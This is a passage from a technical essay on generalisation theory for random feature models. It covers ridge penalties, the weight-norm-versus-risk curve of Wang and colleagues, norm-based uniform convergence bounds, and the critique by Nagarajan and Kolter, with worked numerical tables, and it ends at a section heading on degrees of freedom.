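The peak results from leaving out a standard precaution, a ridge penalty, and recent experiments on real data support this. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) fits random features to 629 images of digits and to 199 records of breast tumours, after corrupting 20% of the training labels. Without a penalty, the test error peaks at p = n, at 0.88 for the digits and 0.47 for the tumours, close to the 0.9 and 0.5 or so that guessing would give. A small ridge penalty removes both peaks.

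Larger widths still give lower risk when the ridge penalty is tuned, so the objection does not support the classical advice to keep models small. In the last column of the table, where each model has its best penalty, the risk at 3,000 features is about half the risk at 300. Tuning the penalty also removes the reason to avoid p = n.

The choice of penalty also matters less as the width grows. At 300 features the risk ranges from 0.41 to infinity depending on λ, while in the last row it is the same to two decimals in every column. Without a penalty, the width matters a lot even among models that fit the training data exactly. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, choosing at random among eight such widths gave an average error on the noisy digits 0.23 higher than that of the best width.

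### Very wide models have a built-in penalty

Mei and Montanari's formulas also show why very wide models need so little ridge. In a very wide ReLU model with these inputs, the similarity between two different inputs is close to a constant plus 0.25 times x·x′/d. The similarity of an input to itself has an extra 0.091 from the nonlinear remainder. In the kernel form of ridge regression, the penalty is a constant added to each training example's similarity to itself, so the remainder acts as a ridge penalty even when none is set. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

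The very wide model behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs with a built-in penalty of about 0.36d, where 0.36 is 0.091 divided by 0.25. The best penalty for that regression is dσ²/b, so when the signal-to-noise ratio b/σ² is above about 2.75, the built-in penalty is already at least as strong as the best one, and any further ridge makes the predictions worse. In the linear example with d = 500, b = 10 and σ² = 1, the best penalty was 50, whereas a very wide ReLU model would have a built-in penalty of about 182.

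Mei and Montanari proved that such a critical ratio exists for each activation. Above it, the best very wide model has a vanishing penalty and nearly interpolates its training data, while below it some ridge helps. The ratio is 2 in the two tables, so a little ridge helps, but it lowers the risk of the widest model only from 0.189 to 0.186.

### Why more features help on other tasks

These results are for evenly spread inputs and targets that are effectively linear. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended them to tasks of any structure. The infinite-width kernel splits the target into a list of patterns. Pattern i has a strength s_i, which measures how readily the kernel picks it up, and a size v_i in the target. A finite model learns a fraction of each pattern, its learnability:

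L_i = s_i/(s_i + γ).

The number γ is the same for every pattern and depends on n, p, λ and the strengths. The learnabilities add up to at most n or p, whichever is smaller, and their sum reaches this limit when λ = 0. The strongest patterns account for most of the sum.

Write D for the sum of the L_i, q for the sum of their squares, and r = (D − q)/(p − q). The risk formula of Simon and colleagues can then be rearranged as

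R + σ² = [Σ v_i²(1 − L_i)(1 − L_i + rL_i) + σ²] / [1 − (q + r(D − q))/n].

Given the learnabilities, the width p affects the risk only through r. An unpenalised model with p < n has r = 1, and r falls to zero as p goes to infinity. The term with r in the numerator is the signal the model loses because it has finitely many features. The term in the denominator is the additional amplification of errors.

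This gives a short proof that more features help. Suppose we widen a model and raise λ to keep γ, and so every L_i, fixed. Then r falls, which shrinks the numerator and increases the denominator, so the risk goes down. Choosing the best λ for the wider model can only lower the risk further. The same argument works for extra examples, because n appears only in the denominator. The improvement is strict as long as the target contains anything the kernel can learn.

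Simon and colleagues present this as resolving the conjecture by Nakkiran and colleagues that more data never hurts under the best penalty. Their proof applies to the formula, which assumes that the patterns behave like independent normal random variables and is not rigorously derived. The counterexample with one clean feature and one rare, noisy feature does not contradict the theorem, because its features are far from normal and its noise is not constant.

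The assumption holds up well on at least one set of real images. Simon and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into things one can ride, such as horses and ships, and things one cannot, such as frogs. They trained random ReLU features on 256 images at widths from 10 to 10,000, with 45 runs for each setting. The measured training and test errors closely matched the formula, and with the best penalty the error fell steadily as the width grew. However, the formula requires the strengths and sizes of the patterns in advance, and they extracted these from 30,000 labelled images.

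They also asked how much ridge is best at infinite width. Suppose that for large i the strengths fall like i^(−α) and the squared sizes v_i² like i^(−β). With many examples, the best penalty then leaves almost no training error, compared with the test error, exactly when

relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

The relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error of an unpenalised fit to noise-free labels. With α = 1.5 and β = 2, it can be as high as two-thirds. Simon and colleagues tested a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found that the best fits had close to zero training error. When they added label noise, the training error of the best fits was no longer close to zero.

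*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) predicts the test error of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without computing the kernel's patterns from the data. It uses only the covariance of the raw pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the target. The experiments varied the number of examples and not the width, so they test the infinite-width end of the theory. The approximation is less accurate on simpler images, worsening from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and is worst on tabular data, whose distributions least resemble normal ones.

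## Test error against weight norm in random feature models

Without a ridge penalty, the test risk R and the weight norm N of a random feature model both go to infinity as the width p approaches the number of examples n. The φ curve of Wang and colleagues plots R against N as the width varies, so it runs off the top right of the graph as p approaches n and returns along a different path. The Stanford lecture notes by Ng and Ma contain an earlier, informal plot of test error against norm, which Wang and colleagues cite as an observation that still lacked a precise theory.

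### Two effective penalties

R and N both depend on the feature table Z, which is random because the training inputs and the first-layer weights are random. Deterministic equivalents work because certain sums over the rows and columns of Z stay close to fixed values when n and p are large, much as the average of many dice rolls stays close to 3.5.

Ridge regression on raw inputs needs only one such step. Suppose the inputs vary with strength s_i along direction i. The fit with penalty λ then behaves, on average, as if we had unlimited data and a penalty of λ* per example, where

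n − λ/λ* = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ*).

With plenty of data, λ* is close to λ/n. With little data it is larger, because the directions that the examples don't determine act like extra ridge regularization.

Random features need the step twice. In the previous section, the model learned a fraction L_i = s_i/(s_i + γ) of pattern i, which has strength s_i and size v_i in the target, and D was the sum of these fractions. Wang and colleagues write ν₂ for γ, and two equations determine it together with a second unknown, ν₁:

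n = D + λ/ν₁

p = D + pν₁/ν₂

The first equation divides the training examples into D used to learn the patterns and a remainder held back by the penalty. It determines ν₁, the penalty per example that would give the same average fit if the model kept its p random features but had unlimited data. The second equation divides the features into D in use and a remainder that are spare. It determines ν₂, the penalty that would give the same average fit if both data and features were unlimited.

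The equations can be rearranged as ν₁ = λ/(n − D) and ν₂ = ν₁p/(p − D), so a shortage of either examples or features raises the effective penalty. A computer can solve them by guessing ν₂, calculating D, getting ν₁ from the second equation, and adjusting the guess until the first equation holds.

The equations simplify as λ shrinks to zero. If p > n, D rises to n, and ν₂ converges to a value λ_n that depends on n but not on p. If p < n, D rises to p, ν₁ falls to zero, and ν₂ converges to a value λ_p that depends only on p.

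The risk formula in the previous section uses the same quantities. Simon and colleagues did not derive it rigorously, but Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved it for finite n and p in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. They bound the formula's error as a percentage of the risk, and the bound does not depend on the number of patterns, which can be infinite. The proof requires a concentration property, meaning that weighted sums of squares of the features rarely stray far from their averages. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) also work in two steps for linear random features, averaging first over the data and then over the features.

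### What the risk and the norm share

The existing results were not enough to calculate N. Wang and colleagues had to extend one of the equivalents, which covered only a plain sum over all directions, to sums with arbitrary weights. With q again standing for the sum of the squares of the L_i, we can rearrange their formula for the norm as

N = p/(p − q) × Σ (L_i²/s_i) × (v_i² + (R + σ²)/n).

The terms come from considering an infinitely wide model. Its average fit contains pattern i with coefficient L_i v_i, and random errors in the training set add a variance of L_i²(R + σ²)/n. The expected square of the coefficient is the square of its average plus this variance. A coefficient c on a pattern of strength s adds c²/s to the squared weight norm, so weaker patterns need larger weights for the same coefficient. The factor p/(p − q) accounts for the increase from having finitely many features.

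The formula for N contains the total test error, R + σ², so a model with a large test error has large weights. N and the test error must therefore diverge together at p = n. But N also contains the signal that the model has learned, through the v_i², and this part grows as the model improves. The same norm can therefore come from a large test error or from learned signal.

### Wide models lie on a straight line

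When p > n and λ goes to zero, the L_i no longer depend on the width. Write M for the missed signal, Σ v_i²(1 − L_i), and R_∞ and N_∞ for the values at infinite width. The formulas then reduce to

R = R_∞ + (M + σ²) × n/(p − n),

N = N_∞ × p/(p − n), where N_∞ = (M + σ²)/λ_n.

Since p/(p − n) equals 1 + n/(p − n), the width enters both lines only through n/(p − n). Eliminating it gives

R = R_∞ + λ_n(N − N_∞).

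Wang and colleagues proved this linear relationship for the over-parameterised regime. As the model widens, its point moves down the line towards (N_∞, R_∞), and risk falls by λ_n for each unit decrease in norm.

If the strengths fall as i^(−α), λ_n is approximately (n/C)^(−α), where C is about 2.4 for α = 1.5. At that α, ten times as much data divides the line's slope by about 30.

### An example with equal strengths

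Take 200 patterns of strength 1 whose squared sizes add up to 10, with n = 100, σ² = 1 and a vanishing penalty. For a model with 200 features, the L_i add up to 100, so each is 0.5 and ν₂ = 1. Then q = 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the previous section's r, (D − q)/(p − q), is 50/150, or one third. The risk formula gives

R + σ² = [10 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5/3) + 1] / [1 − (50 + 50/3)/100] = 13,

so R = 12. The norm formula gives

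N = (200/150) × 0.25 × (10 + 200 × 13/100) = 12.

The table shows other widths.

| Width p | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 70 | 11.3 | 24 |
| 90 | 51.5 | 64 |
| 100 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 110 | 66 | 66 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| far wider | 6 | 6 |

(One of the paper's simplified formulas for narrow models has n where p should be in a denominator. The narrow rows here use the general formula.)

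On the wide branch, the line happens to be R = N. The last row matches the linear regression with 250 examples and 500 features in the earlier table, where the norm and risk were also both 6. They match because an infinitely wide model with equal-strength patterns is linear regression on those patterns, and both cases have half as many examples as unknowns.

At the same norm, the wide branch has lower risk than the narrow one. For example, at a norm of about 12, the risk is 24.7 with 71 features and 12 with 200. Near the threshold, the narrow branch becomes parallel to the wide one, and the gap between them approaches 2(M + σ²), which is 12 here.

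The order was reversed in linear regression, where the under-parameterised fit recovered all the signal. A random feature model with p < n cannot do this, because p random features span only a p-dimensional space of functions.

This example has no U. The risk of a narrow model satisfies

R + σ² = [10(1 − p/200) + 1] / (1 − p/100).

Each new feature recovers 1/200 of the signal but closes 1/100 of the gap between p and n, so the risk rises from the first feature. Every narrow model is worse than always predicting zero (risk 10).

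### Decaying strengths produce the U

The risk falls at first only if a few features capture a large part of the signal, which happens when the strengths and sizes of the patterns decay. In the main figure of Wang and colleagues, n = 100, the noise variance is 0.01, the strengths fall like i^(−1.5), and the squared sizes fall like i^(−2.2) (α = 1.5 and r = 0.4 in their notation). The squared sizes add up to 1.49, which is the risk of always predicting zero.

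The next table gives the formulas' values for this task with a vanishing penalty.

| Width p | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.205 |
| 48 | 12.6 | 0.137 |
| 80 | 45 | 0.233 |
| 100 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 200 | 21.6 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.022 |
| far wider | 10.8 | 0.017 |

The first ten features reduce the risk from 1.49 to 0.341, whereas with equal strengths the first ten raised it. On the narrow branch, the risk is lowest at about 48 features and then rises. Since N grows steadily with p on this branch, the plot of risk against norm has the same U shape as the plot against width, but stretched horizontally.

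Past the threshold, the curve returns along the straight line, which has a slope of 0.0037 and is almost flat compared with the U. Reducing the width from infinity to 200 features doubles the norm and triples the risk, but the risk is still less than half its lowest value on the narrow branch.

A penalty keeps the curve finite. The figure also includes the curve for λ = 0.001, on which the model with 100 features has a norm of about 105 and a risk of 0.41. The two branches join near this point.

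### "U-shaped" and "no double descent"

The abstract of the conference paper reports a "phase transition from under- to over-parameterization, but no double descent behavior." It adds that a more classical U-shaped curve returns when norms measure capacity.

The U appears only among the narrow models, and no theorem establishes it. For decaying strengths, the paper's closed formula for narrow models covers only widths close to n, where the risk is already climbing. The evidence for the U comes from solving the equations numerically and from simulations. The equal-strength example has no U even among the narrow models. The wide models, which are the reason people became interested in double descent, lie on a line.

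Test error does not fall a second time as the norm grows, so "no double descent" is correct in that sense. But error still peaks as the model gets wider. On a graph of error against norm, that peak is at the right-hand end, because the models with the worst errors also have the largest weights.

More seriously, the norm alone does not determine the risk. In the last table, a model with 48 features and one with about 690 both have a norm of 12.6, but their risks are 0.137 and 0.024. To tell which risk applies, we also need to know whether p is above or below n, which is information about the parameter count.

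Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two models can have the same norm and that the over-parameterised one has the lower risk. They present this as a sign that over-parameterisation is still better. Their claim that there are always two such models is slightly too strong, since without a penalty no wide model has a norm below N_∞. In the example, only narrow models have norms below 10.8.

A smaller norm does not mean a smaller error across the whole curve. The model with 20 features has less than half the norm of the infinitely wide one but twelve times its risk. The norm ranks models correctly along the wide branch and on the rising part of the U, where most of the norm comes from error. On the falling part, it ranks them in the wrong order, because the norm grows as the model learns more signal.

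A moderate penalty makes the norm less informative still. The following values are for the same task with λ = 0.5.

| Width p | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.056 |
| far wider | 5.5 | 0.024 |

With this penalty, the risk falls with every increase in width, so the peak and the U shape both disappear. From 50 features to infinitely many, the risk drops by a factor of almost four while the norm stays between 5.5 and about 6, so the curve of risk against norm is nearly vertical over this range. Width predicts the risk much better than the norm does here.

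### Changing the penalty at a fixed width

So far we have held λ fixed and varied p. We can also hold p fixed and vary λ, as practitioners do when they tune the penalty. On any given dataset, a larger λ always gives a smaller norm. Each norm therefore corresponds to exactly one λ and one risk, so the curve cannot double back.

Numerical analysts have drawn a related plot for decades. In a 1992 paper on ill-posed problems, whose solutions are very sensitive to errors in the data, Per Christian Hansen plotted the size of the solution against how badly it fits the data, with one point for each penalty. On logarithmic axes the result often looks like an L, and its corner suggests a sensible penalty. Liu, who co-wrote the φ curve paper, cites Hansen in a talk and calls the plot of test risk against norm an L-curve. Hansen's plot can be drawn from the training data alone, whereas the test risk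 is unknown in practice.

The table shows the sweep for the task with decaying strengths, with the width held at 100, the worst possible choice without a penalty.

| Penalty λ | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.056 |
| 0.13 | 10.5 | 0.063 |
| 0.021 | 24 | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 0.41 |

Test error is U-shaped in the norm. A strong penalty shrinks the signal and a weak one fails to suppress the errors, so the best λ is in between, at about 0.4. The textbook picture of capacity fits this sweep better than it fits the φ curve, because each norm has one test error and there is a single minimum.

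Whether the curve is U-shaped depends on the width, however. In an infinitely wide model on the same task, weakening the penalty from 0.5 to zero lowers the risk from 0.024 to 0.017, and the curve ends before it turns upwards. Such a model's built-in penalty, described in the previous section, is already strong enough for this amount of noise.

Curves for different widths also do not coincide. A model with 40 features and no penalty has a norm of 9.9 and a risk of 0.141. With 100 features and λ = 0.13, the norm is 10.5 and the risk is 0.063. An infinitely wide model with no penalty has a norm of 10.8 and a risk of 0.017. The norms are within 10% of each other, but the risks differ by up to a factor of eight.

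### A scaling law in the norm

A scaling law describes how the error changes by powers of the resources that go into a model. Liu contrasts the familiar version for language models, in which the loss is a sum of one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data, with a law that multiplies a power of n by a power of the norm:

R = Θ(n^a N^b).

The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other as n grows. Wang and colleagues assume that the strengths fall like i^(−α) and the squared sizes like i^(−β), with β between 1 and 1 + α. The width grows as p = n^w and the penalty changes as λ = n^(1−ℓ), for chosen constants w and ℓ. They find five regions of w and ℓ with different exponents a and b.

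We can derive the exponents from the growth rates in their appendix. The number of patterns that the model learns grows as n^t, where t is the smallest of 1, w and ℓ/α. In other words, the data, the width or the penalty sets the limit. The effective penalty ν₂ shrinks as n^(−αt). The risk is then the sum of two parts:

- the missed signal, which shrinks as n^(−(β−1)t), and
- the effect of noise, which grows with t as n^(t−1).

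With the same rates, each part of the formula for N is the corresponding part of R multiplied by n^(αt), so N = Θ(R/ν₂) in every region.

The missed signal dominates the test error when t is below 1/β, and noise dominates when t is above it. If the sample size sets the limit, t is 1 and noise always dominates. If the width or the penalty sets it, either the missed signal or noise can dominate, which makes five regions. Eliminating t leaves three different laws relating test error to weight norm.

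| What sets the limit | Larger part of the risk | R grows like | With α = 1.5, β = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Noise | n^(−α) N | n^(−1.5) N |
| Width or penalty | Noise | n^(−α/(1+α)) N^(1/(1+α)) | n^(−0.6) N^(0.4) |
| Width or penalty | Missed signal | N^(−(β−1)/(1+α−β)) | N^(−4) |

Where noise dominates, the exponent of N is positive, so at a given n the error rises with the norm. Where the missed signal dominates, the exponent is negative, so the error falls as the norm grows. With the exponents in the main figure, it falls as the inverse fourth power of the norm.

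Wang and colleagues report a negative exponent in only one of the five regions. By the derivation above, there should be two such regions, one limited by the width and one by the penalty, with the same exponent in both. The positive exponent for the other region looks like a mistake, unless the exponents are allowed to depend on w. In that case R = Θ(n^(−αw) N) also holds when the width sets the limit, but we can no longer use it to see how the error changes with the norm as we vary the width.

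The data-limited case has a different ambiguity. R stays constant while N grows as n^α, so any a and b with a = −αb would satisfy the law. Choosing b = 1 matches the straight line for wide models, whose slope also shrinks like n^(−α).

At a given n, the lowest risk comes from t = 1/β, where the two parts are equal and R shrinks as n^(−(β−1)/β). For the exponents in the main figure, R shrinks as n^(−0.55), and a width of about n^(0.45) is enough to reach this rate. These rates ignore constant factors, which can be large, as the comparison between 50 features and infinitely many at λ = 0.5 shows. They also don't cover the peak, because setting p equal to n with a very weak penalty breaks the assumption that the denominator in the risk formula stays away from zero.

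### What the proofs cover

The formula for N has two parts, one due to the target and one due to label noise. For random features, Wang and colleagues bound the formula's error at finite n and p only for the noise part. With high probability, the relative error is at most of order n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For the target part, they prove only that the ratio between the true value and the formula tends to one as n and p grow, and they leave a finite-size version to future work. For linear regression, they have finite-size theorems for both parts.

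The gap affects most of the norm in the paper's example. At infinite width with no penalty, about 8.1 of the total norm of 10.8 comes from the target and 2.7 from noise. The finite-size theorem also requires a positive λ, although λ can be as small as any fixed power of 1/n. The curve without a penalty therefore rests on the large-size limit and on simulations.

Those simulations agree closely with the formulas at n = 100, which supports the algebra and shows that 100 examples are enough for the limit to be useful. But Wang and colleagues draw the values of the patterns directly from normal distributions, so no input passes through an activation function. In a real random ReLU model, the patterns are all functions of the same input and cannot be independent. The simulations therefore don't test whether the patterns of real data behave like normal variables. The best evidence so far that they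 do is the match that Simon and colleagues found for the risk on CIFAR-10.

The power-law assumption matters less. The general formulas for R and N hold for any list of strengths and sizes that satisfies the concentration property. The simplified version of the finite-size theorem, the closed formulas for the two branches and the scaling law all assume a power law. The closed formulas also replace infinite sums with integrals. In real tasks, the strengths and the target may not each follow a single power law, and a target with most of its signal in a few weak patterns could give a narrow branch with a different shape.

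## Does a small norm guarantee a small error? Bounds tested on random features

Each point on the random-feature curve is one fitted model, whose norm and risk we can both calculate. Learning theorists first used norms differently, to guarantee a small error in advance. They fix a limit B and consider the norm ball, the set of all functions whose weights satisfy ‖a‖ ≤ B. A uniform convergence bound then limits the gap between test error and training error for every function in the ball at once, on nearly every training set. Because the bound covers whichever function in the ball training produces, theorists don't have to analyse the training procedure.

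### Bartlett's result and a short proof for random features

*Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) summarises Bartlett's 1998 result as showing that the sum of the sizes of the output weights controls how well a two-layer network generalises. This sum can be small however many neurons the network has.

Bartlett's sum uses absolute values, whereas N uses squares. With the factor p^(-1/2) included, his sum is p^(-1/2) Σ |a_j|, which is at most ‖a‖ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality (a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths). A bound on ‖a‖ therefore also bounds his sum.

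For random features, a bound takes only a few lines to derive from the Rademacher complexity of the ball, which measures how well functions in the ball can match pure noise. Each training input x_i gets a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1. For each set of signs, we take the largest average of s_i f(x_i) over the inputs that any function f in the ball achieves. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of these largest values over all sets of signs.

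Write z_i for row i of the feature table Z, so that f(x_i) is the dot product of z_i and a. By Cauchy-Schwarz,

(1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) = (1/n) a · (Σ s_i z_i) ≤ (B/n) ‖Σ s_i z_i‖.

Jensen's inequality implies that the average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the squared length of Σ s_i z_i, every cross term contains a product of two independent signs and averages to zero, which leaves only Σ ‖z_i‖². So

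Rademacher complexity ≤ (B/n) √(Σ ‖z_i‖²) = Bκ/√n,

where κ² is the average of ‖z_i‖² over the training inputs. Because of the factor p^(-1/2), ‖z_i‖² is the mean squared feature at input i, which does not grow with the width. The bound is therefore of order B/√n at any width.

A standard theorem turns this into a guarantee. If we measure error by the absolute difference between prediction and label, the largest gap between test and training error in the ball is, on average over training sets, at most twice the Rademacher complexity. For squared error, the bound is of order B²/√n, because the penalty rises more steeply as the mistake grows. The theorem requires us to choose B before seeing the data, but extending the guarantee to whatever norm the fit reaches adds only a small correction.

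### With noisy labels, more data makes the bound worse

We test the bound on the main example of Wang and colleagues, the task with decaying strengths and a noise variance of 0.01. We use an infinitely wide model with no ridge penalty, so the training error is zero and the bound applies to the whole test error. Fitting the noise makes N grow like n^α, with α = 1.5 here. If we set B = √N, the bound eventually grows like n^((α−1)/2), which is n^0.25.

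| Examples n | Norm N | Risk R | Mean absolute error, guaranteed | Mean absolute error, actual (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 | 0.017 | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 0.0058 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 0.0050 | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 84,000 | 0.0050 | 2.97 | 0.12 |

The risk levels off at (α − 1)σ², half the noise variance, while the guarantee gets steadily worse. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is already weaker than one that needs no data, since always predicting zero has a mean absolute error of at most 1.22.

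Without label noise, the bound on the error falls from 0.92 at 100 examples to 0.094 at 100,000. But the actual error at 100,000 examples is below 0.002, so the bound is still about 50 times too large.

Tuning a ridge penalty as n grows also makes the bound shrink, even with noisy labels. N then grows only like n^0.14, and the bound shrinks like n^(−0.43). So the bound fails for models that fit the noise, which are the models people most wanted to explain.

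### The exact worst case in the ball

A bound can be too large because its proof is crude, or because the ball really does contain functions that fit the training data and predict badly. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, separated these explanations by calculating the worst case exactly. They used the setting of Mei and Montanari, with a purely linear target. They compared three quantities:

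- U, the largest gap between test and training error in the norm ball
- T, the largest test error among functions in the ball that fit the training data exactly
- R, the test error of the minimum-norm fit.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed T in 2020 for a linear regression problem. The inequality R ≤ T ≤ U holds in any ball large enough to contain an exact fit. Yang and colleagues mostly used a ball whose squared radius is 1.5 times the squared norm of the minimum-norm fit.

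The table gives the three quantities for infinitely wide ReLU models and a target with b = 1. In the noisy columns, the noise variance is 0.1, and I have subtracted it from all three quantities. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

| n/d | U, noisy | T, noisy | R, noisy | U, no noise | T, no noise | R, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
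| 10 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.012 | 1.3 | 0.042 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.072 | 0.0010 | 0.45 | 0.0024 | 0.000014 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 0.056 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 |

With noisy labels, U grows like √n and is useless as a guarantee at every size in the table. T levels off at a constant, and R shrinks like 1/n. Without noise, all three go to zero, U like 1/√n, T like 1/n and R like 1/n², so even where uniform convergence works, it greatly overstates how much data the model needs.

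The growth of U shows that the ball contains functions with small training error and large test error. Such a function can get the linear part of the target badly wrong and use the nonlinear part of its features to cancel the mistake at each training input. The norm needed to memorise noisy labels is more than large enough to allow this.

Yang and colleagues tried balls that grow at different rates with n and found that U scales as the squared radius divided by √n. This matches the B²/√n of the classical bound, so the problem does not come from the short proof above either. U therefore shrinks with more data only if the squared radius grows more slowly than √n, but with noisy labels, the minimum squared norm in their model grows in proportion to n.

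T levels off instead of going to zero because the squared radius of the ball is 50% larger than necessary, which leaves room for functions with larger error. This excess makes the limit half the noise variance, or 0.05. With a squared radius only 10% larger than necessary, the limit would be 0.01. In a ball that is only just large enough, the minimum-norm fit is the only function that fits the training data exactly, so T equals R. T is therefore informative about exact fits whose norm is close to the smallest possible, and much less so about other exact fits.

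With n/d = 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, U and T fall towards their infinite-width values at a rate of 1/p, as R does. A bound can therefore predict the effect of width correctly and still wrongly predict that more data increases the error.

Yang and colleagues obtained these power laws by fitting straight lines to their calculated curves on logarithmic axes. The formulas behind the curves rest on two unproved assumptions about random matrices. The theorem also requires a smooth activation, but the plots use the ReLU. Calculating U or T requires knowing the true target, so a practitioner could not compute either one as a guarantee.

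### Norms that grow without label noise

In random feature models, the growth in norms and bounds comes from noisy labels, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found similar growth in trained networks without adding noise. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. As n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two published bounds that depend on such norms grew like n^0.68.

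Choosing a better centre than the initial weights would not shrink the ball much, because networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The bounds improved when training used larger batches of images.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that no choice of ball could fix the problem in general. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. A few input coordinates determine the label, and a much larger number contain only random noise. Training takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The resulting weights are right on the useful coordinates, and on the others they are a signed sum of the training noise. This sum hardly affects predictions on new examples, whose noise is unrelated to it, so the test error is close to zero.

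If we reverse the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set, the classifier gets every example wrong, because the stored trace now points the wrong way and outweighs the useful coordinates. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly all datasets and all the classifiers that training produces on them, so it must cover this classifier together with the reversed dataset. The bound is therefore close to 1, the largest possible value. Excluding functions that training never produces does not help, since training does produce every classifier in the argument, and each has a tiny test error.

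They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the number of training examples n grew to about 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

I think this result is strong evidence against bounds on the gap for all functions in a set, but it doesn't rule out T. The argument relies on a classifier that fails on the given dataset, and T excludes every function that doesn't fit that dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the test error in either direction. They also don't rule out that uniform convergence could work when training includes an explicit penalty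 on the weights. This is consistent with the effect of ridge in the random-feature example.

The result is compatible with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning, because that theorem is about whether a class of functions is learnable in general. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

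### Recent bounds for networks that train both layers

The ball ‖a‖ ≤ B is also a poor fit for networks that train their first layer. Celentano and colleagues give the example of a single-neuron target. An ordinary two-layer network can represent it with one hidden unit, but a random feature model with a non-polynomial activation needs an infinite norm to represent it at infinite width. Theorists therefore often use a path norm, which for a two-layer network can be the sum over hidden neurons of the absolute value of the output weight times the length of the input weight vector.

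*Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) proves that limiting a path norm gives bounds that don't depend on the width. For suitable targets, the risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)). *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2026) improves the rate for ReLU networks to n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better on this class of targets. For images with 784 pixels, the exponents are −0.5006 and −0.5010, so the improvement matters only for inputs with few dimensions. Both results give rates rather than numerical guarantees for a particular network, and both assume that training explicitly controls the path norm.

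A further line of work measures how far the first-layer weights move during training, which is often much less than their norm. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound with two main terms:

- The size of the output weights times the typical size of the features at initialisation, divided by √n. Apart from constants, this is the random-feature bound derived above.
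- A path norm that uses the distance each neuron's input weights have moved instead of their length, times the typical length of an input, divided by √n.

If the first layer stays frozen, the path norm is zero and only the random-feature bound remains.

Lei and Xie evaluated their bound, with all its constants, on two-layer ReLU networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, or aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widths ran from 64 to 262,144 on MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The largest network had over 200 million parameters and was trained on 13,007 images. Their loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. Of the bounds they compared, theirs was the only one that stayed below 1 in every setting.

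This is real progress, but it is far from predicting the error. Random guessing gets about half of these images wrong, and 1s and 7s are easy to tell apart, so a bound below 1 can still be many times the true error. Lei and Xie compare their bound with earlier bounds, not with measured test errors.

Training also stopped early, once the training error was below 0.1 or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. This gave the networks much less opportunity to memorise noisy labels, and memorising them is what made the norm grow so quickly in the random feature models. Lei and Xie varied the width but kept the number of examples n fixed, so their experiments don't test whether their path norm grows with n, as the distance from initialisation did in Nagarajan and Kolter's networks.

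## The same models measured by degrees of freedom and effective parameters

Weight norm is one candidate for the horizontal axis. Another is the degrees of freedom of a fitted model, which statisticians have long used and recent work has adapted to models that fit their training data exactly. We can calculate most of these measures for the same random feature models and compare them directly.

### Degrees of freedom

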